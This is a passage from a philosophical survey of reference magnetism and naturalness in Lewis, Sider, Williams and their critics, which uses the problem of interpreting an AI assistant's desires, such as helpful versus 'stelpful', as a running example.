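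The best evidence for the orthodox interpretation is Lewis's paper *Putnam's Paradox*. Hilary Putnam had argued that a scientific theory that was ideal by our own standards could not be false. As long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of things and properties to its words makes it true. If a correct assignment only had to make the theory true, every such theory would be true. Lewis replied that a correct assignment must also give the words fairly natural referents, and there may be no assignment that does both.

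Schwarz argues that Lewis was only showing how Putnam could escape his own conclusion. Lewis himself held that a language gets its meaning from conventions, which consist largely of what speakers intend and expect of one another. He never held that words mean whatever makes our total theory true. He also warned that he was accepting Putnam's focus on language for the sake of discussion, and that it would be better to start with attitudes. Schwarz adds that Lewis often defended views he did not hold.

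Schwarz doubts that naturalness helps much even in interpreting attitudes. We could interpret Mary as wanting mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, but we hardly need a ranking of properties to reject that interpretation, because we know that people don't want such things. This seems right to me for human beings, but we have no comparable knowledge of what AI models don't want. A general rule in favour of natural contents would therefore be more useful for interpreting the assistant than for interpreting Mary.

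Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride reply that Lewis meant what he wrote in *Putnam's Paradox*. They argue that his earlier theory had given truth conditions only to whole sentences, so he could add an account of what individual words refer to without contradicting himself. They also cite his letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate "content of thought (or language)" requires reference magnetism.

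In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz (2019) answers that Putnam's conclusion was about whether whole theories are true, so a reply to it has to be about more than individual words. He finds the letters compatible with naturalness influencing what words mean indirectly, by affecting what people think. He also mentions a 1993 footnote that his opponents missed, in which Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought" and cited *Putnam's Paradox*. Schwarz is not sure what to make of the footnote.

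I find Schwarz's reading more convincing, because the pages on thought in the 1983 paper do not rely on inner words. But the disagreement hardly affects Karl or the assistant, since both sides agree that Lewis wanted naturalness to constrain the contents of thoughts.

Weatherson takes a position between Schwarz and the orthodoxy. His main claim is that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only because it matters to rationality. He also claims that "use plus naturalness" is a handy rule of thumb and not Lewis's theory, and that "predication plus naturalness" is a better rule but can still fail. Finally, he claims that Lewis's real theory escapes some objections that Robert Williams raised against the orthodox version.

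Weatherson gives four arguments for this. One is that Lewis's text describes a chain from naturalness to reasonableness, then to the charitable interpretation of minds, and only then to language. Another is that the orthodox theory has no advantage in the standard case. A speaker who has seen many green emeralds has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green but not that all are grue, so charity already determines what she means by "All emeralds are green".

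In extreme cases, the orthodox theory could wrongly imply that a man who says "The beer is in the fridge" is making a claim about a mathematical structure, if the structure is natural enough. But then we could not explain why his friend gets up and walks to the fridge. The word "use" is also a problem. If it covers only observable circumstances, adding naturalness will not fix meanings. If it also covers what speakers and hearers believe, naturalness has already been taken into account in settling those beliefs.

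Weatherson also argues that naturalness in the theory of rationality is not the same as naturalness in metaphysics. Living in a world where all emeralds are green is one property, and living in a world where all emeralds are grue is another. If one thing in a world has either property, everything in that world has it, so neither property makes things much alike, and neither figures in laws of nature. Yet it takes far less evidence to believe that one has the green property. Weatherson calls a property epistemically natural to the extent that believing it takes little evidence, compared with equally strong alternatives. He says everyone needs some such distinction, since otherwise our evidence would give us equal reason to expect the next emerald to be green, blue, red or purple. But it need not be the distinction used in physics, and it might depend on how people actually generalise.

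This version suits the assistant better in one way, because it doesn't require defining "helpful" in terms of charge and mass. But it gives up some of what Lewis wanted, since he thought interpretation needed an independent distinction among properties. If "natural" means "easy to believe reasonably", then the claim that reasonable beliefs favour natural contents is close to a tautology.

Epistemic naturalness also doesn't cover desires. Suppose the assistant never learns how its answers turn out. It thinks B is as likely to help as not, so we can pair each world where B helps with an equally probable one where B fails. Swapping the worlds in each pair leaves the assistant's credences unchanged and only moves the values. Under this new interpretation, the assistant wants its answer to help if it gives A and to fail if it gives B. B is still worth 5. The new interpretation matches the plain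 one on everything the assistant does and believes. If it is wrong, that must be because the desire is unreasonable, which a standard for how much evidence a belief needs can't show. Lewis's example of the Monday births suggests that he wanted naturalness to count against such desires directly.

### Credences that choices do not reveal

Lewis's argument also assumes that fit and charity together can narrow the possible interpretations to a few sensible candidates. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, doubt this. They think the best case for interpretationism rests on theorems that recover an agent's credences and values from its preferences, and they argue that every such theorem has at least one of three faults: it allows several conflicting interpretations, it demands more of preferences than any real agent satisfies, or it needs facts about preferences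 that nobody could infer from the physical facts.

A problem with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the one Lewis had in mind, is that it doesn't rule out conflicting interpretations. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, an agent named Karla considers having a successful career while it snows in London and having one while it snows in Copenhagen. The invented numbers below show how her preferences could leave open which of the two she thinks is more likely.

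| Possibility | Interpretation 1: credence, value | Interpretation 2: credence, value | Credence × value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, snow only in London | 0.3, 20 | 0.4, 15 | 6 |
| Success, snow only in Copenhagen | 0.2, 90 | 0.5, 36 | 18 |
| Anything else | 0.5, −48 | 0.1, −240 | −24 |

In Jeffrey's theory, how much Karla wants something to be true is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. On both interpretations, she ranks the three possibilities, and every "or" combination of them, in the same order. But she thinks London is more likely on Interpretation 1 and Copenhagen is more likely on Interpretation 2. New evidence would not help us choose between the interpretations, because their preferences still agree after we update both on the same information. Naturalness doesn't help either, since snow in London is as natural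 as snow in Copenhagen.

We could remove the slack by assuming that, for anything Karla considers, she would like something else better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like this and see no reason why a creature would have to be like this to have beliefs.

Elliott replies that Lewis never tried to get credences from preferences alone. In a letter, Lewis said he was inspired by the project of recovering credences and values from choices, but his theory also includes evidence and the limits on reasonable belief. If Karla knows the climates of the two cities, an interpretation that disregards this knowledge is uncharitable, whatever her preferences are. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we can't apply charity until we know Karla's evidence and initial beliefs. Elliott answers that we interpret her experiences, beliefs, desires and options together and choose the package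 that does best as a whole, so we don't need to know any of them first.

I think this defends Lewis well against the charge that he relied on the theorems. It also makes his theory depend more on charity, and Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched what charity requires.

### When reason permits more than one belief

Buchanan and Dogramaci address this point in *Representation and Rationality*, where they challenge the view that the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl most rational, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. They argue that the view faces a problem whether a body of evidence can permit several rational responses, as permissivists say, or only ever permits one, as defenders of uniqueness say.

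Suppose permissivism is true, and Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl believes the next one will be green, while a cautious Karl with the same evidence suspends judgement. Each loves green and blue emeralds equally, and both go looking for the next one. The bold Karl goes because he expects a green emerald, but the cautious Karl goes partly because it might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci think the two could share all their dispositions to act. They would then have the same evidence, behave the same way and be equally rational, but still have different beliefs. Both have ordinary thoughts about green and blue, so naturalness can't break the tie between the two interpretations.

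Elliott argues that Lewis did not think the best interpretation makes people as rational as possible. According to folk psychology, people are roughly rational, and an interpretation can be wrong because it makes someone too sensible. This is a fair reading of Lewis, but I don't think it answers the objection. A lower standard of rationality allows more interpretations, so it should produce more ties.

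A better reply draws on another part of Lewis's theory, which Elliott emphasises. For Lewis, beliefs are inner states, and we identify them by what they typically do in creatures of the same kind. The two Karls could be in different brain states, one of which, in other people, usually goes with expecting green emeralds. They would then differ in belief even if they never differed in behaviour. This reply is harder to apply to the assistant. Exact copies of it have the same dispositions, so we learn nothing new by comparing them, and models with different weights may not have the same internal states.

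Lewis could also accept that in some cases there is no fact about whether Karl is fairly confident or slightly less confident. He tolerated a little indeterminacy, and this difference is small. He could not tolerate indeterminacy between green and grue, but permissivism does not imply it. A permissivist can say that the evidence allows Karl to expect a green emerald or to keep an open mind, but not to expect a grue one.

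If uniqueness is true instead, there is exactly one credence that Karl ought to have about the next emerald, so charity has a definite target. But something has to make that credence the right one, and a rough ranking that places green above grue gives no reason to prefer 0.83 to 0.82. Lewis might say that some facts about what is rational have no deeper explanation, and Weatherson reports that Lewis did believe in such facts. Those facts would then have to include what it is reasonable for something like the assistant to believe, given whatever counts as its evidence.

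## Sider on naturalness and explanation

Lewis's case for natural contents depends on which beliefs and desires are reasonable, and nobody has worked out what is reasonable for an AI assistant. Theodore Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) supports a similar constraint without relying on reasonableness. Sider assumes that we can explain some of what people say and do by citing what their words refer to, and he argues that a bizarre relation between words and things could not provide such explanations. The main idea comes from a 2007 paper by Robert Williams.

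Sider illustrates Putnam's argument with a bizarre interpretation of English. If an interpretation only had to make certain accepted sentences true, such as "Every pig is an animal", we could take "pig" to stand for hard-boiled eggs and "has wings" to stand for edible things, which makes "Some pigs have wings" true. To keep "Every pig is an animal" true, we take "animal" to stand for eggs. The second strange assignment makes up for the first, as when we exchange worlds, and we can usually do the same for the rest of the language. Adding the sentence "Predicates stand for natural properties" to the accepted ones doesn't help, because we can reinterpret "natural" as well, so naturalness has to be a condition on the interpretation itself.

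### The argument from explanation

Suppose a teacher writes on the board that maiasaurs, a kind of dinosaur, travelled in herds of up to 10,000. Part of the reason those marks are on the board is that they refer to maiasaurs. Reference also helps to explain why a pupil who wants to know more goes to the dinosaur shelf in the library. We can set out Sider's argument like this:

1. Some of what people say and do has a good explanation in terms of what their words refer to.
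2. Good explanations do not use wildly unnatural terms.
3. So reference is not a wildly unnatural relation.
4. Only a wildly unnatural relation would connect people's words with bizarre referents.
5. So people's words do not have bizarre referents.

To support the second premise, Sider points out that nobody could explain the stock market by an arbitrary correlation with the motions of the planets. He also invents "gruegenes", properties that an animal has because of the physical make-up of the nearest pair of blue jeans. There are so many gruegenes that some will match inherited traits as closely as real genes do, but no biologist would take them seriously.

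The fourth premise depends on reference not being fundamental. If reference were fundamental, it could connect our words with anything, as a brute fact. Sider thinks that it must have some basis in simpler facts, and that for any relation connecting us with bizarre referents, there is another relation, with a simpler basis, that connects us with ordinary ones. He admits that it is unclear what sort of basis an explanatory relation needs. The problem of scale arises again here, because reference is about as far from physics as helpfulness is.

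Sider's argument leaves open what reference is, so it can be combined with various theories. Ruth Millikan, for example, holds that reference is a relation that natural selection favoured for storing and communicating information. Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, treats Millikan's theory as a rival to Lewis's and prefers hers because it rests on evolutionary biology, whereas "natural" is vague and often applied arbitrarily. Sider's answer is that gerrymandered relations could also fit Millikan's description, and that she should reject them for the same reason biologists reject gruegenes. If he is right, her theory needs naturalness too, however vague the notion is.

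### Structure beyond properties

Sider uses "structure" for what natural terms capture. He imagines a universe full of fluid, half red and half blue. The people who encounter it ignore the boundary between the colours and divide the universe along a diagonal, calling everything on one side "bred" and everything on the other "rue". They say nothing false, but Sider thinks they are missing something, because their concepts don't match the way their world divides.

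Lewis applied naturalness to properties and relations. Sider extends it to logical vocabulary, including quantifiers such as "there is" and connectives such as "or", because many questions in metaphysics depend on logical words. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether there are tables in addition to particles arranged like tables. Sider invents the word "schmexists", which is to "exists" as "grue" is to "green", and stipulates that "there schmexists an F" means that some sentence in his book contains a predicate for being an F.

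An interpreter could also hide a gerrymandered desire in the logic. Let "schnot p" mean p if the number of stars is odd, and not p if it is even. Then we can describe the mixed interpretation by saying that the assistant wants its answer to be schnot helpful. Someone who checked only the predicates would find nothing wrong, since "helpful" is the only one. (Lewis would notice, because he ranks whole contents.)

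Sud reaches a related conclusion by proof in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*. A preference for natural predicates leaves the meaning of "there is" radically indeterminate, given a weak assumption about what a language can express. Under a slightly stronger assumption, it leaves the predicates indeterminate as well. Sud concludes that anyone who relies on natural predicates to avoid indeterminacy should also accept that some logical vocabulary is more natural than its rivals.

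Gabriele Contessa objected that he couldn't see what in the world could attract the reference of "exist" or "or". Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, replied that someone could believe in structure and still deny that "or" captures any of it. That reply protects his general view, but if no connective is more natural than any other, we lose our reason for objecting to "schnot".

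### Can naturalness override judgement?

Before Sider's book, Weatherson gave naturalness a more ambitious role. *What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) argues that a word can mean a natural property even when speakers' judgements about particular cases go against it. Its main example is "knows". Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief, but most philosophers would say that she does not know the time. Edmund Gettier used such cases against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers gave it up.

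Weatherson thinks this may have been a mistake. On his account, a word means whichever property best balances agreement with speakers' judgements and naturalness. Justified true belief fits their judgements about Gettier's cases badly, but it combines a few simple and important features, while rival definitions tend to be complicated. There may be no other reasonably natural relation close to how people use "knows".

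Weatherson denies that he is just changing the meaning of the word. He argues that people who once said "Whales are fish" said something false, rather than using "fish" correctly in a sense that included whales. Natural properties are scarce, so people can use a word somewhat differently and still mean the same thing by it. A child who says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys has a mistaken political view, but one who says it is fair that dreams are purple probably means something else by "fair".

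Weatherson claims only that the theory that knowledge is justified true belief could still be true. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines his defence and concludes that the theory is false. But the principle behind his argument matters for interpretation, because it would allow us to credit a system with an ordinary concept even if the system consistently misapplied that concept in some cases.

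Sider accepts that naturalness can override use for theoretical words such as "mass", which physicists introduced to stand for something fundamental. He doubts that it does so for ordinary words. Suppose everything a community calls an "amulet" is gold, except for one silver ornament. Being gold is much more natural than being an ornament that people think protects them, and it fits almost everything the community says about amulets. But "amulet" obviously doesn't mean gold, and the silver ornament is an amulet. In a similar example from John Hawthorne, a physically special line through the Ural Mountains would not automatically be the border of Europe.

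Sider concludes that the right candidate isn't always the most natural one, but is never a gruesome one. Naturalness is then more like a minimum standard than a tie-breaker or a weight. The mixed interpretation of the assistant would fail this standard even if it fitted slightly better than the plain one. An interpretation on which the assistant wants to help unless the message contains a certain rare phrase is harder to judge, because Sider doesn't specify how unnatural a candidate has to be to fail.

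### Doubts about magnetism

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, doubts that naturalness does much to fix reference independently of what speakers' concepts aim at. "Gold" refers to the element, not to anything that is either the element or fool's gold. But informed speakers judge this for themselves, so a preference for the natural kind seems to be part of their concept of gold. The preference is weaker for "weight" than for "mass", and weaker still for "Canberra", as expected if it comes from speakers' attitudes.

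He then asks whether naturalness could ever override the judgements of speakers who know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully about them. If it could, Europe might turn out to be a rectangle, and almost everyone would be wrong about its borders. If it couldn't, it is hard to see what naturalness adds to those judgements. Naturalness might still break ties, but then it would only need to fix the meaning of the word "natural", and speakers' own theories could fix the meanings of their other words. Chalmers finds this picture odd.

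Sider can agree that Europe is not a rectangle, since he needs naturalness only to exclude the gruesome candidates. In *Metametaphysics*, he also allows that magnetism may not outweigh a bad fit with use. We can't interpret the assistant just by asking what its concepts aim at, because what they aim at is part of what we are trying to find out.

Chalmers agrees that something other than a thinker's own theory must help fix content. He suggests consciousness for some basic concepts and patterns of inference for others. He also leaves room for naturalness where a thinker's dispositions are irrational or don't settle the matter, as with whether someone is adding or quadding. An interpreter of the assistant may need naturalness only in this limited role, because exchanging worlds leaves all the assistant's dispositions to act unchanged. If the assistant isn't conscious, inference and naturalness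 will have to fix more of its content.

Azzouni (2017), in *Reference Magnetism*, rejects the doctrine altogether. On one version, the structure of the world adds to what speakers can do to make their words refer. Azzouni's analogy is ultraviolet light, which existed in ancient Greece but couldn't be referred to by the Greeks, mostly because they couldn't see it. I doubt this troubles Sider, who uses structure to choose among the candidates that speakers' use leaves open, not to extend what speakers can refer to.

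Azzouni's doubts about whether linguists need a notion of reference are more serious for Sider, because they challenge his first premise. In an example from Noam Chomsky, someone says that London is unhappy and polluted and should be rebuilt 100 miles away. "London" doesn't seem to refer to any single object here, since the people are unhappy, the air is polluted, and the thing to be rebuilt can change its location. Chomsky thinks the standard notion of reference is useless for linguists. Sider says he can't settle this dispute and assumes that some explanations in terms of reference succeed. He adds that even people who think reference plays little part in the conventional meanings of words usually accept that speakers refer to things.

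Azzouni also points out that Williams, whose argument Sider adopts, thinks the approach ultimately fails. He complains that Sider doesn't mention this or explain how he would answer Williams's objection.

### Natural relations and unnatural referents

Even if reference is a natural relation, not everything we refer to has to be natural. The word "grue" refers to grue in the ordinary way, because Goodman defined the word and other people use it as he defined it. Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, uses this example against the theory that a word means the most natural property that fits its use. Before time t, everything people call "grue" is green, so being green seems to fit their use of the word. Being green is also more natural than being grue, but "grue" does not mean green. A defender of the theory could reply that accepting Goodman's definition is part of using the word,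 so being green doesn't fit its use after all.

Sider's argument allows an ordinary relation to connect a word with a gerrymandered property when something about the speakers, such as a definition, explains the connection. Likewise, the assistant could want its answers to be stelpful if its developers had somehow taught it to care about the number of stars. The argument excludes a bizarre content that nothing about the assistant explains.

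### Explaining what a model does

We can apply Sider's argument to desires by treating wanting, like reference, as a relation that explains behaviour. Suppose the assistant has only answered questions about cooking, and its developers now let it book appointments. If it wants to help and understands calendars, we can expect it to avoid double bookings. We couldn't predict this from a list of the answers it wanted to give to past questions. New situations also let us reject interpretations that fitted past behaviour by accident and now make false predictions.

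We can't reject the mixed interpretation for lack of fit, because it predicts every booking correctly. Sider adds a standard for the explanation itself. To apply the mixed interpretation to the calendar, we work out which bookings would help and then reverse the result wherever the number of stars is even, but nothing the assistant has learned explains why the stars should matter.

Someone who started with "stelpful" could say that we are the ones reversing things. Sider therefore needs a way to tell which terms to start with, and he suggests looking for the best combination of concepts and theory, judged by how much it predicts and how simple its laws are. We could then assess "helpful" by its place in simple generalisations about the assistant, without defining it in terms of physics.

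Dorr tested this suggestion by replacing "mass" throughout a physical theory with a word for the seventeenth root of mass. The new theory has the same form, so it is equally simple. Sider replied that the new theory conflicts with what we know, such as the ratio of a proton's mass to an electron's, and that his method supports this knowledge along with the concept of mass. The reply is weaker in our case, because replacing "helpful" with "stelpful" in the plain interpretation gives the mixed one, which conflicts with nothing we know about how the assistant behaves.

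The plain interpretation may explain the assistant's behaviour better than the reversed one, even though their contents are about equally natural. If the assistant generally believes what users write, the reversed interpretation needs an exception saying that the assistant treats reports about whether an answer helped as evidence of the opposite. If there are no such reports, and nothing else the assistant has learned bears on whether its answers help, the two interpretations may explain its behaviour equally well.

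Sider's argument would then give us no reason to choose. Elsewhere in his book, he asks whether the pope is a bachelor. The answer depends on whether "bachelor" means an unmarried man or an unmarried man who is eligible to marry. Neither meaning matches the structure of the world better, so he concludes that the question is only about how we use the word. By the same reasoning, whether the assistant wants to help might be only a question about how we use "wants". This is hard to accept when the alternative is that it wants to leave people unhelped.

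## Williams on eligibility as simplicity

Sider took his main idea from Williams's *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), though Williams ended up doubting it. The paper derives the preference for natural referents from the standards by which we judge any theory. An interpretation of a language is a theory about that language, and simpler theories are better. For Lewis, a theory is simple if it is short when written in the most natural terms. Williams then shows that, by this standard, our words could turn out to refer to numbers.

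### Shuffling three objects

In interpretationism about language, we first collect facts about whole sentences, then look for an assignment of things to names and properties to predicates that accounts for those facts. Williams concentrates on a simple version, in which the facts are that certain sentences are true. These sentences are the platitudes that speakers think too obvious to question, and a correct assignment has to make them true.

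The permutation argument, which Putnam popularised, shows that this requirement leaves reference wide open. Suppose the world contains only Billy, the Taj Mahal and the Moon. Billy is running, and the other two are famous. We can move every name on to the next object, and move the predicates in the same way:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Billy" | Billy | the Taj Mahal |
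| "The Taj Mahal" | the Taj Mahal | the Moon |
| "The Moon" | the Moon | Billy |
| "runs" | applies to Billy | applies to the Taj Mahal |
| "is famous" | applies to the Taj Mahal and the Moon | applies to the Moon and Billy |

"Billy runs" is still true, because "Billy" now stands for the Taj Mahal and "runs" applies to the Taj Mahal. "The Moon runs" is still false, because "the Moon" stands for Billy and "runs" no longer applies to him. "Something famous runs" is false on both interpretations, since no object falls under both predicates.

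The same thing happens with any number of objects. The object that replaces x is called the image of x. A name that stood for x now stands for the image of x, and a predicate that applied to x now applies to the image of x. A sentence that combines the name and the predicate therefore keeps its truth value. So do sentences with "not", "and" or "everything", because each object has exactly one image and no two objects share one. There are five such rearrangements for three named objects and more than three million for ten.

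If we rearrange the objects in every possible world, we change what the words stand for but not the truth conditions of any sentence. Two strange assignments cancel out, as they do when we exchange worlds, but exchanging worlds changes what the assistant wants.

Donald Davidson accepted that there is no fact about which object a name refers to. Williams (2007), in *The price of inscrutability*, examines the drawbacks of agreeing with him. Williams finds the most persuasive drawback in deductive reasoning, where we rely on words having the same reference from one step to the next.

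### Why simplicity favours ordinary referents

Williams starts with a puzzle about laws of nature. Someone could add to the true theory of particle physics a law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so both theories fit everything that happens. If only particular events make laws true, we can't use fit to decide whether the extra law holds. On Lewis's account, the laws come from the theory that best combines simplicity with information. The extra law doesn't count as one because it complicates the theory without explaining anything.

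Interpretations of a language pose the same problem, and Williams gives the same answer. On his view, the correct interpretation is the best theory of the facts about sentences. Simplicity, as well as fit, makes a theory better. We measure simplicity as Lewis did for laws, with the theory written in perfectly natural terms. Lewis held each of these views for other reasons, and together they give us the constraint on reference.

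For example, a theory of English might have a clause saying that "runs" applies to a thing if and only if it runs. To measure the clause, we replace its last word with a definition in physical terms, which might take 10,000 symbols. The permuted theory says that "runs" applies to a thing if and only if it is the image of something that runs. This takes the same 10,000 symbols plus a description of the rearrangement. The clauses for other predicates also get longer, so the permuted theory is less simple. An interpretation's eligibility depends on the total length of its clauses.

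This derivation makes the constraint less arbitrary, because it doesn't single out natural properties just to exclude unwelcome interpretations, and it doesn't require speakers to be reasonable. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, adds that if the correct theory of a language is by definition the best one, then linguists who look for simple theories are using the right method. This advantage matters more to people who study a language from outside, such as those interpreting an AI model, than to its speakers, who rarely find out what they mean by comparing theories.

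The argument shows only that the descriptions we have of permuted interpretations are longer than those of ordinary ones. Shorter descriptions may exist, so ordinary interpretations aren't guaranteed to be the simplest. A symmetry could also produce a tie. In the arithmetic of complex numbers, for example, we can swap the two square roots of minus one throughout, and everything true stays true. Neither root is more natural than the other. Williams thinks we might accept some indeterminacy in a case like this. The plain and reversed interpretations of the assistant are symmetrical in much the same way, but indeterminacy between them is harder to accept.

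### Interpreting everything as numbers

Permuted interpretations are longer because we build them out of ordinary ones. Williams therefore looks for a deviant interpretation that we can build from scratch. He finds one using the logician Leon Henkin's 1949 proof that any consistent theory in standard logic has an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. The proof also shows how to build such an interpretation, which Williams illustrates with a theory that contains only "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog".

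1. Give each claim about "something" a named example. We add "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Keep adding sentences, without contradiction, until the theory contains every sentence of its language or the negation of that sentence. (A larger theory may need many rounds of these two steps.)
3. Let each name stand for itself, so that "Fido" stands for the word "Fido". If the theory says that two names belong to the same thing, group them together. Let "dog" apply to the word "Fido", because the theory contains "Fido is a dog".
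4. Replace the words with numbers, using 0 for "Fido" and 1 for "Betsy".

The word "dog" now applies to 0 but not to 1, so "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog" are both true under this interpretation, even though it contains no dogs.

We can apply the recipe to all the platitudes that a community accepts, such as that grass is green and penguins can't fly. Williams assumes that these could all be true together in a world with finitely many things. The recipe then gives an interpretation that uses only finitely many numbers, which we can specify by listing the numbers to which each predicate applies. The list would be enormous, but it would have a definite length.

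Someone might object that our own platitudes include arithmetic, which requires infinitely many numbers. Williams asks us to consider a more cautious community that has no opinion on whether there are infinitely many numbers. We can use arithmetic to interpret its members even if they don't accept it themselves.

The ordinary interpretation is enormous too, because defining "dog" and "penguin" in terms of physics takes so many steps. Nobody knows which interpretation is longer in our world, but Williams describes worlds in which the arithmetical one is shorter. One such world is like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. Its inhabitants accept the same platitudes as we do, so the same catalogue makes them true, and it is no longer than in our world. The ordinary interpretation is longer, because its definitions have to go down another level to reach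 fundamental terms.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the catalogue takes 1,000 million symbols, the ordinary interpretation takes 600 million in our world, and each extra level doubles the length of the ordinary interpretation. With one extra level, the ordinary interpretation takes 1,200 million symbols, more than the catalogue, and so loses. Whatever the real figures are, enough extra levels will have this result. Williams calls the worlds where this happens Pythagorean. He claims only that the arithmetical interpretation would beat every sensible one in such a world, not that it would be the best of all.

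This is worse than the indeterminacy that naturalness was supposed to cure, since the inhabitants' words would definitely not refer to dogs and penguins. What those words did refer to would also depend on particles far below the level of anything that affects their lives. Our own world may be Pythagorean too, and we have no good reason to be confident that it isn't, so we wouldn't know what our own words refer to.

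Williams directs this argument at the version of interpretationism that starts from platitudes. Lewis's own theory starts from what speakers believe when they use a sentence, and Williams leaves open whether that theory has a similar problem. But the argument shows that naturalness, measured by definition length, can favour an absurd interpretation when the only other requirement is to make the right sentences true.

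### Drobňák's reply

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, finds a gap in the argument. The arithmetical interpretation makes the platitudes true whatever lies beneath the quarks, so its fit doesn't depend on microphysics. But its naturalness still might, because naturalness depends on how we define the things that an interpretation assigns to words, and we can't infer that from fit.

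Drobňák argues that if no chain of definitions connects the arithmetical interpretation to fundamental properties, it has no degree of naturalness and so isn't a competitor to other interpretations. He compares it to the theory that consciousness comes from a divine spark in the soul. Nobody can test that theory, so it isn't even a bad competitor to neuroscientists' theories.

Suppose we instead define the arithmetical interpretation in fundamental mathematical terms. Its definition might take 2,000 connectives (words like "and" and "or"), while the ordinary interpretation takes 2,500 in physical terms. Drobňák denies that this would make the arithmetical interpretation more natural. It would be like comparing one high jump in centimetres with another in inches when nobody knows the conversion rate. He concludes that all the candidates must be defined in the same fundamental terms.

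The gap is smaller than Drobňák suggests, because Williams doesn't rely on fit alone. He also assumes that we can specify the mathematical vocabulary in natural terms, at a finite length that is the same in every world, and the dispute is about this assumption. If he is right, the catalogue's length is also the same in every world, because it mentions only numbers.

Drobňák is right that counting a mathematical term and a physical term equally needs justification. But a defender of Williams could try to put both interpretations into one vocabulary. Lewis's basic terms already include some logic, and he thought of properties as classes, so it would not be strange to add "is a member of". We can then construct the numbers out of classes. Zero is the class with no members, one is the class whose only member is zero, and so on. Both interpretations could then be stated using the same basic terms,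 though the arithmetical one would not need the physical terms.

Requiring a connection to physics also causes a problem. If "dog" can't refer to numbers because numbers have no definition in physical terms, then "seven" can't refer to a number either. Drobňák supports the requirement by saying that the main function of language is to represent the world around us. This is a sensible reason to deny that "dog" refers to numbers, but it is about what language is for, and we could accept it without measuring how natural anything is.

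### Is the choice of basic terms a convention?

Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks why we should measure definitions in Lewis's basic terms. He imagines two theorists. Sensible Sandy follows Lewis. Crazy Cate permutes the objects in the universe, and her basic predicates apply to the images, under this permutation, of the things with natural properties. By her measure, a permuted interpretation of English is simpler than the ordinary one.

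Sandy and Cate disagree about what every name refers to but agree on every sentence's truth conditions. Adapting an argument by Hartry Field, Williams suggests that if nothing about meaning besides truth conditions matters to the rest of our theories, the choice between their interpretations is a convention, like driving on the left. Some conventions are still worse than others. If a country had everyone change sides of the road at midday, a driver whose watch had stopped would end up on the wrong side. Cate's convention is similarly defective because it makes everything needlessly complicated. In other cases, such as whether the basic vocabulary should contain "part of" or "overlaps", there may be no reason to prefer either option.

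This argument applies only to differences that don't change the content of whole sentences. Williams contrasts Cate with someone who interprets "there is" as covering only a certain region. A wish that there be no suffering then becomes a wish that there be no suffering in that region, and the difference matters to us. The plain and mixed interpretations of the assistant also differ about the whole content of a desire. By Williams's test, we can't treat the choice between them as a mere convention.

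### Eligibility without perfect naturalness

The problem of scale made Williams doubt that we could define ordinary things such as shoes and string in physical terms at all. In his 2011 draft, he considers several repairs, including Schaffer's proposal to let sciences other than physics supply natural properties. This would shorten many definitions, but shoes and string would still need long ones. If biology can supply basic terms, it is also hard to see why psychology and linguistics can't. Reference might then be one of the basic relations, and the theory would no longer explain it in terms of anything else.

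Another repair takes "more natural than" as basic, without defining it by distance from physics. We can then say that green is more natural than grue and leave it at that. But a theory of interpretation has to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of properties may not provide one. Williams imagines three interpretations, A, B and C, that differ only over three words:

| Word | Most natural referent | Second | Least natural referent |
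|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A's | B's | C's |
| "tree" | B's | C's | A's |
| "human" | C's | A's | B's |

A is more natural than B on two of the three words, B is more natural than C on two, and C is more natural than A on two. The same kind of cycle can arise in elections when voters rank three candidates. If we had definition lengths, we could compare the total for each interpretation, but a ranking alone has no quantities to add. The plain interpretation of the assistant avoids this problem if it assigns the more natural content wherever it differs from the mixed one. But two interpretations of a complicated system might each be more natural in different places.

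Williams also considers keeping definition length but dropping naturalness, by measuring definitions in some chosen language, perhaps even English. Something is then eligible if it meets any condition on a long, arbitrary list: being a shoe, or string, or sealing wax, and so on through the dictionary. Following Field, Williams argues that whether this is acceptable depends on whether reference explains anything. Satisfying an arbitrary list explains very little, so reference can't depend on one if it explains what people do, as Sider assumes. The arbitrariness may be harmless if reference explains nothing.

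The last option in the draft is to explain what words refer to by what thoughts are about. Suppose English speakers have a convention of accepting "That square is red" only when they believe, of a certain square, that it is red. The belief already connects the sentence with the square and with redness, which leaves little room to permute the referents of its words. But we then need to explain what gives the belief its content.

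### Reasons in place of naturalness

Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018) offers an answer that doesn't assume a ranking of properties. He takes for granted what a person's experiences represent and what she is doing when she acts. On his view, the correct interpretation of her other mental states is the one on which she responds best to good reasons. Consistency among her attitudes isn't enough, because a person could consistently have no opinions about anything beyond her immediate surroundings and not care what happens beyond them. Lewis's argument shows that we could interpret anyone this way. We reject such interpretations because people have good reasons to believe and care about more than this.

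As on Weatherson's reading of Lewis, someone who has seen many green emeralds then counts as believing that all emeralds are green, not grue, because she has good reason to believe only that they are green. This requires a theory of good reasons, which people can dispute. For example, anyone who thinks that every consistent set of initial credences is reasonable will say that the person who saw the emeralds could just as reasonably believe that they are all grue.

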